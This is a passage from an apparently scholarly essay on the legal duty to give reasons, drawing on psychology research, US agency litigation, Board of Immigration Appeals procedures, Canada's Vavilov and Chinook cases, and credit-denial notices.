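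In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed that improper factors could influence Chinese judges and showed that the judges might use a range of legal techniques to rationalise the biased result. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study apparently had no idea what had influenced them, but a judge who dislikes a defendant may be aware of it and leave it out of her opinion because she knows it should not count. An appeals court would see the same opinion whether or not she was aware of her bias.

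Spamann and Klöhn's judges, who stayed biased, wrote their reasons after giving a verdict and could not go back and change it, whereas Liu's judges, who improved, wrote theirs first. The timing may explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in the cases, the judges and what the judges had to write.

Research on hiring provides better evidence on timing. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. Participants tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had. When he was better educated, they said that education was important, but they gave it less weight when the woman was better educated. Each explanation would look reasonable on its own. The bias is visible only when someone compares the explanations and sees that the criteria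 changed with the candidate.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found the same pattern with applicants for police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education, and participants redefined what the job required to suit the man. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning which applicant was male. This suggests that adjusting the criteria helped people reach a discriminatory choice as well as defend it.

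Liu's judges already knew about the bribe when they started to write, whereas Uhlmann and Cohen's participants settled their criteria before they had the information that would have tempted them to change those criteria. Settling criteria that early is a stronger safeguard. Engel explains that people who have to make sense of ambiguous evidence use it to form a provisional view and then reinterpret it to fit that view. A judge could therefore write reasons before her verdict but after she has, in effect, made up her mind, much as some AI models settle on an answer before they finish reasoning.

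An agency can commit to criteria in advance only when it expects to make similar decisions repeatedly. The SEC could have done so after *Chenery*, but without a general rule it stayed free to redefine what mattered each time. An agency writing its first airbag standard already knows the options and who supports each one, so it is too late to choose the criteria without that knowledge. Committing in advance also doesn't fix biased criteria, such as a job requirement chosen because few women meet it.

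### When people criticise themselves and when they defend themselves

Most of these experiments concern what happens when people produce reasons, but a duty to give reasons usually also involves someone who will judge those reasons. Psychologists call this accountability, which means that people expect they may have to justify themselves to others and will face some consequence, even just a disdainful look, if the justification fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences people's decisions, "but it's not always good".

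Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when it helps. Seidenfeld (2001), in *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules*, summarises their answer. Having to explain a decision tends to make people more self-critical if:

- they know about it before they commit themselves;
- they do not know what the audience wants to hear;
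- the audience will judge how they reached the decision and not whether it likes the result;
- they regard the audience as legitimate.

The timing matters because people who have already committed themselves to a decision put their effort into defending it. Seidenfeld attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their values. Professionals want to believe that they do their jobs well, so they feel uncomfortable if they can't defend a recommendation convincingly. A stronger defence relieves the discomfort whether or not the recommendation was right.

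Someone who has not made up her mind and does not know the audience's views has to anticipate objections from several directions, and may find that some of them are good. If she knows what the audience wants, it is easier to provide it. In one experiment that Seidenfeld describes, participants had to divide financial aid among students who would drop out without enough of it, and there was not enough money for everyone. Participants who were answerable to the applicants tended to give every applicant some money, but too little to keep them enrolled.

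In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates rated performances they had watched on video. Seidenfeld reports that accountability made the ratings more accurate when nobody was pressing for a particular result. But participants who had learned that their boss thought past ratings were too low were more likely to inflate their ratings if they had to account for them.

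The same thing seems to happen among working professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

Seidenfeld cites an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992) in which business students made investment decisions. Students who expected to be judged on their strategy were less likely to keep funding a failing investment than students who expected to be judged on the result. People who must answer for results tend to become more committed to what they have already done.

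People see an audience as illegitimate if it has no good reason to be interested, and they may not try very hard for it. They also see an audience as illegitimate if it aims to change their beliefs, and they then hold those beliefs more firmly.

### How far an agency meets these conditions

Seidenfeld (2002) applied this research to American regulators in *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*. He concluded that hard-look review encourages agency staff to take more care when they write rules, which makes them less prone to the usual biases. He thinks this care takes significant extra time and analysis.

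The fit is good in several respects. Staff who begin work on an important regulation know that somebody will probably sue. They don't know which judges will hear the case, so they can't write to suit one judge's tastes. The test in *State Farm* is, at least officially, about how the agency reasoned.

Seidenfeld contrasts the courts with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews cost-benefit analyses of major rules. EPA staff may not know which OMB official will read their analysis, but they know that these officials concentrate on the costs of regulation. Under President Reagan, staff could easily see the exercise as an attempt to stop them from regulating. If they did, psychological research would lead us to expect them to rig the analysis to support the rule they already wanted, or to do a careless job and wait for OMB's comments.

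The evidence on whether agencies did their analyses carefully is unclear. Seidenfeld cites documented cases in which agencies put together a rough estimate, and others in which staff took great care. In some analyses, a stricter rule than the one the agency proposed would have produced the largest net benefit. The staff may have been overstating their case, or they may have thought that the public would not accept the stricter rule. Seidenfeld concludes that White House and congressional oversight is unlikely to improve the quality of most rules, though it does bring them closer to what powerful politicians want, which some people would consider a benefit.

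Seidenfeld's favourable view of the courts depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that judges assess the process, but he admits that they also respond to the outcome, and the votes that Miles and Sunstein counted support that admission. The assumption that staff don't know who the judges will be is better founded, but this only prevents staff from pleasing a particular judge. It doesn't guarantee that they will reconsider the rule. McGarity describes staff who prepare an answer to every conceivable objection. This fits the prediction that an unknown audience makes people think about more points of view, but staff with no intention of changing their minds could do the same. Psychologists often measure self-criticism by how many perspectives people consider in what they write, so a purely defensive document could score very well.

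The timing is also less favourable when the staff who write an agency's reasons receive the conclusion from above, even if the agency knew from the start that it would have to explain itself. Elaine Duke decided to end DACA the day after the Attorney General told her that it was unlawful. Wilbur Ross wanted a citizenship question long before anyone in his department had a reason for it. Staff who start writing in such cases are in the same position as people who learn about the review after committing themselves.

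The staff also answer to their own superiors, who have made their wishes clear, and only much later to judges, whose wishes they can only guess. Mero and Motowidlo's experiment is probably the closest to this situation, and it suggests that the superiors will have considerable influence. The prospect of review may still help staff who want to resist a superior, as Pedersen said it did at the EPA, but that is a claim about bargaining power inside an agency, not about how an individual thinks.

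None of this is necessarily a problem for a court that asks only whether an agency's reasons justify its decision. Seidenfeld, in *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, argues that courts have always asked this, and that agency reasons are justifications, not motives. On that view, the law doesn't require agencies to do what Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to do, which was to identify what caused their choices. The census case is harder to fit into this account, since the Supreme Court rejected a justification there as contrived.

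### When one person decides and another writes

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who decides also produces the reasons. Liu's published article includes an exception, in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as American judges often have their law clerks draft opinions. Liu found that delegation reinforced the judges' biases.

This fits judges' accounts of opinions that "won't write", where a result that seemed right turns out to be indefensible once they try to justify it on paper. *Reason Writing Reduces Emotional Judging* quotes several judges who describe this experience. A judge who has someone else write the draft never has it. Delegation may also reassure her that somebody competent will find a way to support the result, although this alone would not explain why she becomes more biased rather than staying the same.

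In a real institution, a clerk drafting an opinion can tell the judge that she can't find a sound written justification for the decision, and agency staff can do the same with a political appointee. Whether this restrains the decision depends on factors the experiments were not designed to measure. A junior official who finds a flaw has to tell a superior, who may have already announced the policy, whereas someone who finds a flaw in her own argument can quietly change her mind.

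A superior can also look for someone else to write the justification. When Ross's aide needed an agency to request the citizenship question, two declined before the Justice Department agreed. In a large organisation, a refusal may only delay the decision until the task reaches somebody more willing or more inventive. A lone decision-maker who can't think of a good reason has nobody else to ask, so experiments on individuals could overstate how much a duty to give reasons constrains an organisation. They could also understate it, because people in an organisation disagree with one another, and a written draft gives them something to object to.

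The *Chenery* rule does not help with this because it counts time from the official decision. The psychologically important moment is when the decision-maker became committed, which may be months earlier and leave no record.

The judges in Liu's experiment also had no appeal court to worry about. According to the China Justice Observer, some Chinese judges write as little as possible in their judgments because a fuller explanation gives the parties and the appeal court more mistakes to find. American agencies face the opposite pressure and write too much. In both countries writers are thinking about the reviewer, and it is hard to say how much of the benefit of private reflection remains when they do so.

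Field trials could answer some of these questions, but they are rare. Engel explains that courts are reluctant to assign parties to different procedures at random because the outcome of a real case matters so much to them, and that confidentiality prevents researchers from observing deliberations. It would be easier to run a laboratory experiment that pairs deciders with writers and allows only some of the writers to send a decision back when they cannot justify it. If deciders made better choices only when the writer had that power, it would suggest that somebody's ability to refuse provides more protection than the act of writing.

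## What agencies do when reasons are rejected, and what the duty costs

After a remand, an agency can drop its decision, change it or give better reasons for it. In *Chenery* the SEC kept its order and wrote new reasons, and Mayorkas did much the same when he ended the "Remain in Mexico" policy a second time. If agencies always did this, the duty to give reasons would do little except make the file longer.

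Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed up cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually got major changes in about 40% of them. Administrative lawyers had mostly assumed that these rulings changed more. Schuck and Elliott observed that almost everyone who wrote about improving judicial review took it for granted that a ruling controls what the agency does next.

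Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, looked instead at whether agencies eventually put their policies into effect after the D.C. Circuit had rejected their rules as arbitrary. He found that they usually did, for rules rejected between 1985 and 1995. This is compatible with the 40% figure, because an agency can make a major concession to a challenger and still keep most of its policy. Schuck and Elliott also counted individual decisions, which are easier to reverse than national rules.

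### Immigrants and veterans who won in court

The most detailed figures come from immigration. Christopher Walker had collected 239 cases that appeals courts sent back to the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that hears appeals against deportation. In *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, Walker and Saywell (2019) used freedom-of-information requests to find out what happened next, and matched 213 of the cases to later decisions. The immigrant won at least some of the relief originally sought in 108 of these (51%) and lost in 44 (21%). Officials closed or terminated another 34, and most of the rest were still pending.

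Without the remand, most of these people would have faced deportation, so the courts plainly affected the outcome. It is harder to tell how often officials changed their view of the same facts, because some people qualified to stay for other reasons while their cases were pending. The median case took 1.6 years after the remand and the longest took 9.2, and at least four people died in that time. The group was also far more likely to have lawyers (92%) than people in deportation cases generally (fewer than 40%).

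The board's written decisions show more clearly how it responded. It discussed the court's reasoning in 79% of the cases, and at length in about a quarter. In one, it admitted and corrected a mistake about the date of a criminal conviction. In another, it considered the court's objections and wrote, "we respectfully reaffirm our prior determination". In a third, an immigration judge responded to the remand by finding for the first time that the asylum seeker was not credible. The appeals court lost patience and declared the person eligible for asylum without sending the case back again.

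Veterans' benefits are a much less encouraging example. Ridgway (2018) reports that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims does not engage with the merits in 80% of the cases it returns to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. According to decades of data, these remands have greatly lengthened the process without changing the rate at which the board grants claims. Ridgway adds that the remands did not correlate strongly with changed outcomes, which matters because an unchanged overall rate could hide some individual successes.

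How the courts wrote their rulings may explain part of the difference. A court that identifies a wrong date gives the agency a specific error to correct. If the court says only that the explanation was inadequate, an overworked board can add a few paragraphs and deny the claim again.

### Waiting for another president

Most remands come without a deadline. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that unless a court gives specific orders, an agency has almost as much discretion after losing as it had at the start. The rejected decision joins a long list of other work. Whether the agency hurries or stalls may depend on whether the policy suits the current president and on who might be president next. Glicksman and Hammond offer these as hypotheses for others to test.

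One example is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. Most of the electricity companies that had challenged the rule then asked the lower court to leave it in force, because they had already invested in pollution controls and were recovering the cost. The court did so. The EPA reissued its decision in early 2016, during President Obama's last year in office, using cost data it already had. By then the companies had largely complied with the rule.

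In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that the EPA had not properly justified its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The ruling required the EPA to address the question, but the agency's answer depended heavily on who was president. In 2008, under President Bush, it published reasons for not regulating the gases. In 2009, under President Obama, it found that they endangered public health and welfare, which committed it to regulating them. In February 2026, under President Trump, it repealed that finding.

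Delay therefore gives people a reason to sue even if they expect the agency to fix its explanation. A company that can hold up a rule until the next election may never have to comply with it. DACA's supporters also benefited from delay when the Trump administration ran out of time to end the programme again.

### What followed four famous defeats

The highway in *Overton Park* never went through the park. After a long hearing into how the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had decided to approve the route, a trial court sent the decision back to him. In January 1973 Volpe announced that he could not find that the park route had no feasible and prudent alternative. Tennessee kept looking for an acceptable version and gave up in 1981.

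The same official considered the same road and reached the opposite result, which looks like a change of mind. But besides asking for reasons, the Supreme Court had read the statute as protecting parks unless the alternatives presented unique problems. Under that reading, the route would have been very hard to defend however well Volpe wrote. Opposition to urban motorways had also grown in the meantime.

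After *State Farm*, which faulted NHTSA for ignoring airbags, the Reagan administration had to reconsider passive restraints. In 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase them in, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for such laws and many states passed them, but too few met Dole's conditions, so the requirement took effect. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags.

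The same president was in office for both the cancellation and Dole's rule, so the Supreme Court's ruling probably affected the result. The ruling may not have persuaded anyone that the cancellation was a mistake. Dole had found a compromise she could defend in court, and it gave the car industry a chance to avoid the requirement.

The EPA's defeat over asbestos had a very different effect. The agency had worked for ten years on its 1989 rule, which banned most asbestos products in stages. An appeals court struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), mainly because the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives to a ban, which the statute required it to do. The agency did not try again, and made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals, until Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only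 type of asbestos that companies still imported.

Nothing suggests that the EPA had come to think asbestos was safe. But ten years of work had failed to justify a ban on even such a notorious substance, so officials had little reason to spend another ten years trying. Asbestos use fell anyway, partly because manufacturers feared lawsuits, so the defeat did less harm than it might have.

OSHA also gave up after *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), in which the appeals court threw out all 428 of its new limits on workplace chemicals, including those that nobody had challenged. That left older limits in force, many of which dated from 1971 and rested on even older research. OSHA has since set new limits for only a handful of substances, such as silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017. On its website, OSHA says many of its limits are outdated and lists stricter ones from other organisations.

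OSHA had adopted the 1971 limits in bulk, under a temporary power that let it skip the usual procedures. By requiring a careful explanation of each new limit, the court left in place old limits that nobody had explained nearly as carefully. A duty that applies only when an agency changes something tends to protect existing rules, although *State Farm* shows that it can protect a rule from hasty repeal.

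The challengers in all four cases blocked the decision they had sued over, at least for many years. These cases are poor evidence of what usually happens, because lawyers remember a ruling partly for its consequences. Jordan's broader sample suggests that agencies usually recover. Still, the asbestos and workplace cases show that a count of final results can be misleading, because it treats an agency that abandoned a rule after learning it was bad the same as one that ran out of money and patience.

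### Whether the duty slows agencies down

Lawyers call this second problem "ossification". McGarity argues that the effort of defensive drafting makes agencies write fewer rules and look for other ways to make policy. Seidenfeld, who defends hard-look review, accepts that agencies such as the EPA lack the resources to write all the rules Congress has told them to. By April 1988 the EPA had met only 15 of 66 deadlines in the main hazardous-waste law.

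The best-known case study is a 1990 history of NHTSA by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. Congress created the agency to set safety standards for new cars. After several defeats in court in the 1970s, NHTSA largely retreated from this work and concentrated on recalls. Judges who were suspicious of ambitious standards were comfortable with recalls, which only required them to decide whether a particular part was defective. But a recall only removes defects from cars already on the road, while a standard can make every new car safer than its designers had planned.

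Congress and the White House added to the burden that courts imposed. Congress requires agencies to study effects on the environment and on small businesses, and the White House wants cost-benefit analyses. Seidenfeld points out that these demands add to one another, because each study gives judges more material to use against the agency. In 1991, for example, a judge stopped the construction of a post office because the Postal Service's own assessment showed that the building would be completely out of character with its surroundings. The judge rejected the Postal Service's argument that landscaping would soften the effect.

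By 2012 hundreds of articles had cited McGarity's argument, but few people had tested it. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that Interior Department agencies proposed or issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the period up to 1975 with the later years, when ossification had supposedly set in, and found the evidence for ossification "mixed at best". In the later period the department still issued historically large numbers of rules, and issued them relatively quickly. Their earlier study of rules from across the government between 1983 and 2006 had also found little sign of ossification.

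Their work poses a serious problem for the claim that American rulemaking in general has stalled. It is weaker evidence about the rules that most worried McGarity. Interior's rules include the annual hunting seasons for migratory birds, which few people challenge. An agency can issue hundreds of such rules on time while one major safety standard takes a decade. A study of proposed rules also omits rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose.

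Some critics of judicial review wanted to abolish it for agency rules. Yackee and Yackee warn that this could sacrifice accountability and better reasoning to solve a problem that may not be widespread. Reducing the demands on a few agencies that face constant litigation, such as OSHA, would fit the evidence better.

Agencies' explanations have grown longer. Phillips and Moffa report that the average rule took up about two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in the 1970s and now takes up about ten. Much of the growth is in the preamble, where the agency explains the rule and answers comments. Agencies began to write longer preambles after the D.C. Circuit warned them in 1968 that it would not search the record to work out their reasons.

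Moffa's earlier research found that rules with longer preambles were not significantly more likely to survive a challenge in court. But agencies probably write the longest preambles for the rules they expect opponents to attack, so long preambles may help vulnerable rules that would otherwise do worse than average. We therefore can't tell from this research whether judges respond to effort, as Stephenson suggests they do.

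Phillips and Moffa want courts to let agencies defend a rule with memos and emails that staff wrote while developing it. They think the SEC could easily have used such documents in the share-buyback case to show that it had considered the points the court said it had missed. This is more attractive than letting lawyers invent new reasons, because the documents would show what staff were thinking at the time. But the agency would choose which emails to produce, and its opponents would reasonably ask to see the others. Those could undermine the agency's stated reasons, as internal files did in the census case.

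A shorter preamble would also give the public less guidance. Phillips and Moffa cite Stack's argument that long preambles help people understand what a rule means and how the agency will apply it. A company trying to follow a rule can read the preamble but would probably never see the emails.

### Ways round the duty

An agency can avoid much of the burden by announcing a policy without issuing a formal rule, for example in guidance about when it intends to enforce a law. Guidance has no legal force of its own, but as Seidenfeld explains, companies often comply because they don't want to risk a penalty. The agency doesn't have to invite comments, and courts often refuse to hear a challenge until it applies the policy to someone. The White House and Congress tend to give guidance little attention, because most of it deals with details that affect few people.

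Guidance can also weaken a rule that an agency has not repealed. In May 2025 the Department of Labor told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule about which workers count as independent contractors. The rule remained in effect, and workers could still rely on it in private lawsuits. Repealing it would have required a public explanation that opponents could challenge. Courts rarely review a decision not to enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that agencies generally decide how to use their limited resources.

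The Administrative Procedure Act also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency still has to explain briefly why the exception applies, and a court can find the rule arbitrary. But the agency issues the rule before outsiders have pointed out gaps in its reasoning, which removes the main source of the objections that make explanations long.

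In a memorandum in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to identify regulations that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. He argued that keeping plainly unlawful regulations was against the public interest. The EPA had lost two of the ten cases, *Michigan v. EPA* and *Ohio v. EPA*, because it left something important out of its reasoning, so the administration was using rulings that required more careful reasoning to justify a quicker procedure.

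The memorandum's argument is reasonable if a court has already declared the regulation unlawful. Otherwise, the regulation's legality is often exactly what the public would want to comment on. The D.C. Circuit has long said that courts should accept claims of good cause only reluctantly. In 2012 it rejected an EPA rule, issued under the good-cause exception, that let a struggling engine manufacturer pay penalties to keep selling engines that did not meet a new emissions standard. The court did not consider the company's difficulties an emergency.

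In November 2025, the same court suspended a Department of Transportation rule while the case continued. The rule, which had taken effect immediately, restricted commercial driving licences for many immigrants. The court found that the department had probably not followed the proper procedure and had failed to explain how the rule would improve safety. The department's own figures suggested that these drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but accounted for about 0.2% of fatal crashes. This rule added restrictions, but an agency that relies on the exception to remove them faces the same two risks.

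Agencies work hard to avoid the duty, which shows that it affects them, but not which part of it they want to avoid. An official may use guidance because she can't defend her policy, or because she can but doesn't want to spend three years doing so.

### What win rates leave out

A study found that no more than 35% of the EPA's rules ended up in court. Scholars, journalists and successive heads of the agency had repeated for years that the figure was 80%, though nobody had counted. Since most rules are never challenged in court, they don't appear in statistics about how often agencies win. The rules that do appear are not a random sample, because opponents sue when they have a lot to gain and think they have a good chance of winning.

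Suppose an agency plans 100 rules, of which 60 are sound and 40 are weak. It expects strict judges, so it drops 30 of the weak ones. Opponents challenge the 10 remaining weak rules and 10 of the sound ones, and the court strikes down only the weak ones. The agency has won half its cases, and the duty to give reasons has stopped all 40 weak rules.

Now suppose judges decide by tossing a coin. The agency sees no point in dropping any rules, so it issues all 100. Opponents challenge 20 at random, and the court strikes down ten. The duty has done nothing to separate good rules from bad ones, but the agency has again won half its cases, so someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell these situations apart.

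The same difficulty affects much larger studies. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz examined whether agencies won more often when the law required judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. He used language models, checked against experts' work, to classify the outcomes of about 500,000 published federal court cases going back to 1875. He found no consistent connection. Agencies did not clearly do better after the courts became more deferential in the late 1930s, or after *Chevron* in 1984.

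This might mean that the doctrine made no difference to judges, or that more lenient judges encouraged agencies to try bolder interpretations, and the extra losses from these cancelled out the gains. Stiglitz partly addresses this ambiguity by calculating the results under the best and worst assumptions about which cases reached court, but he thinks some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. His study is about disputes over what statutes mean, but agencies can adjust their explanations to judges' expectations just as easily.

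Stiglitz suspects that judges' workload matters more than the official standard, since busy courts don't have time to re-examine most decisions. He suggests studying what happened when Congress gave judges more law clerks in 1930 and created more judgeships in 1978. Changes like these could let judges examine agencies' decisions more closely without any change in the law. The added resources would not solve the whole problem, because agencies might respond to closer scrutiny by writing more cautious rules.

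A study of verdicts would count the 1992 ruling on OSHA's exposure limits as a single defeat for the agency. It would miss the limits that OSHA might have issued over the next three decades, because limits that were never issued couldn't be challenged in court.

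## Reasons for decisions made in bulk, by officials and by algorithms

Most decisions that governments and companies have to explain concern one person's deportation, visa or loan, unlike a limit on a workplace chemical. They take minutes and resemble thousands of others made the same month. An official with ten minutes per case can't write a new explanation each time, so she picks a standard paragraph. Reusing that paragraph takes almost no effort, so it lacks the signal that Stephenson thinks a court can find in an explanation that took a lot of work.

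Few of the people affected challenge the result. In the American immigration courts, people appealed fewer than 10% of judges' decisions over two recent years, according to The Independent's *DOJ wants to turbocharge deportations by swiftly dismissing immigration court appeals*. Some of those who didn't appeal had won or had no case, but many lack a lawyer or the money to appeal. Seidenfeld credits the prospect of review with making agency staff careful, but for these officials that prospect is remote.

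### An appeals board that stopped writing opinions

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of immigration judges, who are Justice Department officials. In February 2002, when the Board had a large backlog, Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed that single members decide most appeals instead of the usual panels of three. He also wanted more "affirmances without opinion", which are short standard orders that uphold the judge's decision without giving the Board's own reasons.

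The Board began issuing more summary rulings months before the new rules took effect on 25 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that they rose from 9% of decisions in February to 38% in March and to more than half by August. Members issued 16,275 decisions without explanation between March and late September. A study posted by AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, reports that the share of appeals that succeeded fell from one in four to one in ten over the same period.

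The standard order could only uphold the judge, so a member who wanted to reject an appeal could often just sign it, while a member who thought the immigrant should win had to write something. The option that required no writing at the Board was therefore usually deportation. In Stiglitz's study, contracting officials moved towards competition when it was the option that required no written justification.

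Other changes make it hard to say how much the missing opinions mattered. The Department of Justice also imposed time limits, told the Board to stop re-examining facts unless the judge had clearly erred, and cut the Board from 19 sitting members to 11. The new standard for facts can't easily explain the fall, which began months before the standard took effect. But members knew from February that some would lose their seats, and this may have made them reluctant to rule against the government. The Board may also have cleared its backlog by starting with the weakest appeals.

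Immigrants who lost at the Board turned to the federal courts. According to the AILA study, the share of Board decisions they challenged there tripled to about 15% in the year to October 2002. The Department of Justice later claimed that the courts were not reversing the Board at a significantly different rate, citing feedback from some courts and from its own litigation office. It also reported that the backlog had fallen from 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006.

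Even if the department was right, a steady reversal rate offers limited reassurance, because the number of reversals still rises when more decisions reach the courts. If courts reverse 10% of the cases they hear, they reverse five of every thousand Board decisions when 5% reach them and fifteen when 15% do. One would also expect the extra cases to be weaker on average and to lower the rate, so a steady rate suggests that the Board was making more mistakes. Some courts were also reversing the Board very often. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court had overturned the Board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 cases it had decided on the merits in a year.

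Courts nevertheless accepted the procedure. In *Denko v. INS*, an asylum seeker argued unsuccessfully that the procedure left the appeals court with no Board decision to review. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2003) rejected a similar challenge from Marwan Albathani, a Lebanese Christian who feared Hezbollah. It noted that the member who dismissed his appeal had decided more than 50 cases that day, about one every ten minutes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit was stricter in the case of a refugee named Smriko, which raised the unsettled question of whether refugees lose that status when they become permanent residents. It held that the Board member in that case had acted arbitrarily by not addressing a question that the Board was supposed to answer.

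When the Board affirms without opinion, the courts review the immigration judge's reasons. This satisfies the *Chenery* rule, since the judge gave those reasons at the time. But the Board's regulations only require the member to find that the judge reached the right result and that any errors were harmless. The court will treat the judge's reasoning as the government's even if the member thinks part of it was wrong.

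### Dismissal by default

By 2025 the backlog was far larger than in 2002. Pending appeals rose from 37,285 in fiscal year 2015 to 202,946 in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). A single member usually decided each appeal on the merits, and could affirm without opinion, write a brief order or refer a difficult case to a panel of three.

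In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim rule that made dismissal the default for immigration appeals. A single member would dismiss each appeal "without further consideration" unless she referred it to the whole Board and a majority voted within ten days of filing to hear it. Any court reviewing the dismissal would then review the immigration judge's reasons. Under the 2002 procedure, a member at least had to decide that the result was correct.

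Judge Randolph Moss struck down the default and two related provisions on 8 March, the day before they were due to take effect, because the department had not invited public comment first. The department therefore considered public comments before publishing a final rule on 17 November. The final rule made what NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) calls "minor changes", and it covers decisions that immigration judges issue from 17 December 2026.

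The department does face a large backlog. According to The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026), the Board received 169,538 appeals in fiscal year 2026 and ended it with 325,774 pending. The government has moved to reduce the Board to 15 members. If those 15 shared the new appeals equally, each would have about 45 per working day and roughly ten minutes for each appeal, which is the pace the court noted in Albathani's case. The government could appoint more members instead, but the department said in February that extra resources would not be enough without major reform.

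The final rule also makes it harder to tell the Board what went wrong. Most people now have 10 days to appeal instead of 30, and they lose any argument they leave out of the initial notice. Only 33% of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024. Immigration judges often give their decisions orally, and they no longer review the transcripts (Sury 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). A federal court may therefore have to review a deportation decision using a transcript that the immigration judge never checked.

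The Administrative Procedure Act still required the department to explain the rule itself. In 2021 a court blocked an earlier package of changes partly because the department had ignored a report it had commissioned on the same problems. But even a good reason for dismissing most appeals, such as that most are weak, does not explain why a particular person's appeal failed.

### Reasons first in Canada

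Canadian courts start from the reasons the official gave the person affected. The leading case is *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), about a man born in Toronto whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship because the law excludes children of foreign governments' employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found her decision unreasonable because she had not addressed strong arguments that the exclusion covered only employees with diplomatic immunity.

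*Vavilov* requires judges to read the official's reasons before forming their own view, and to ask whether those reasons justify the result given the law, the evidence and the person's arguments. As under *Chenery*, a court may not supply missing reasons itself. The reasons must also reflect the stakes, so an official owes a fuller explanation for deporting someone than for refusing a parking permit. The American Board does nearly the opposite, giving the least explanation in cases where people may lose their home or their safety.

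In *Judicial Review of Study Permit Refusals*, Meurrens summarises a 2023 ruling in which the court accepted that visa officers face "a deluge of applications". Their reasons for refusing an application can be short but must cover the key points. Since 2018 many officers have used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information from many applications in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt.

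In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada considered one such refusal. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course in Canada. Her production business had closed during the pandemic, and she wanted to learn how to run a new one. The officer doubted that she would go home afterwards, writing that the course was not a "logical progression", that it was unclear why someone with a business to maintain would study, and that Mehrara's ties to Iran were weaker because her child would travel with her.

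Justice Battista set the refusal aside after comparing these reasons with the application. Mehrara had explained how the course fitted her plans and that her old business had stopped operating. Her husband was staying in Iran, and the officer did not say why one relative in Canada outweighed another at home. Battista also quoted an earlier ruling that refusing a permit because the applicant is bringing a child amounts to refusing everyone who travels with family. This is a useful test for a standard paragraph, since a reason that would justify refusing nearly everyone can't explain why the officer refused this person.

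Mehrara's lawyers also challenged Chinook itself. They wanted the officer's working notes and the spreadsheet, and they asked the court to stop presuming that officers using Chinook had read the whole file. Battista refused. He said that an officer's passing thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court assesses the final reasons. The same court had already held in *Haghshenas* that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable, as the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains.

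This approach protected Mehrara because the reasons she was given did not fit her file. It would not help an applicant whose officer chose a standard paragraph without reading the file, if the paragraph happened to fit. The best evidence of that would come from comparing many files, for example if an officer gave hundreds of people the same sentence within an hour. The volume of decisions makes such comparisons possible, but each court sees only one refusal. The government also deleted Chinook's material every day, which Battista said "may not reflect best practice".

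### Why a lender said no

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. It also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Lenders can include the statement in the refusal or tell applicants how to request it. This duty makes it harder to hide discrimination and gives applicants a chance to correct mistakes.

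Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or a low credit score. The official commentary adds that a lender using a scoring system must name the factors it scored and may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

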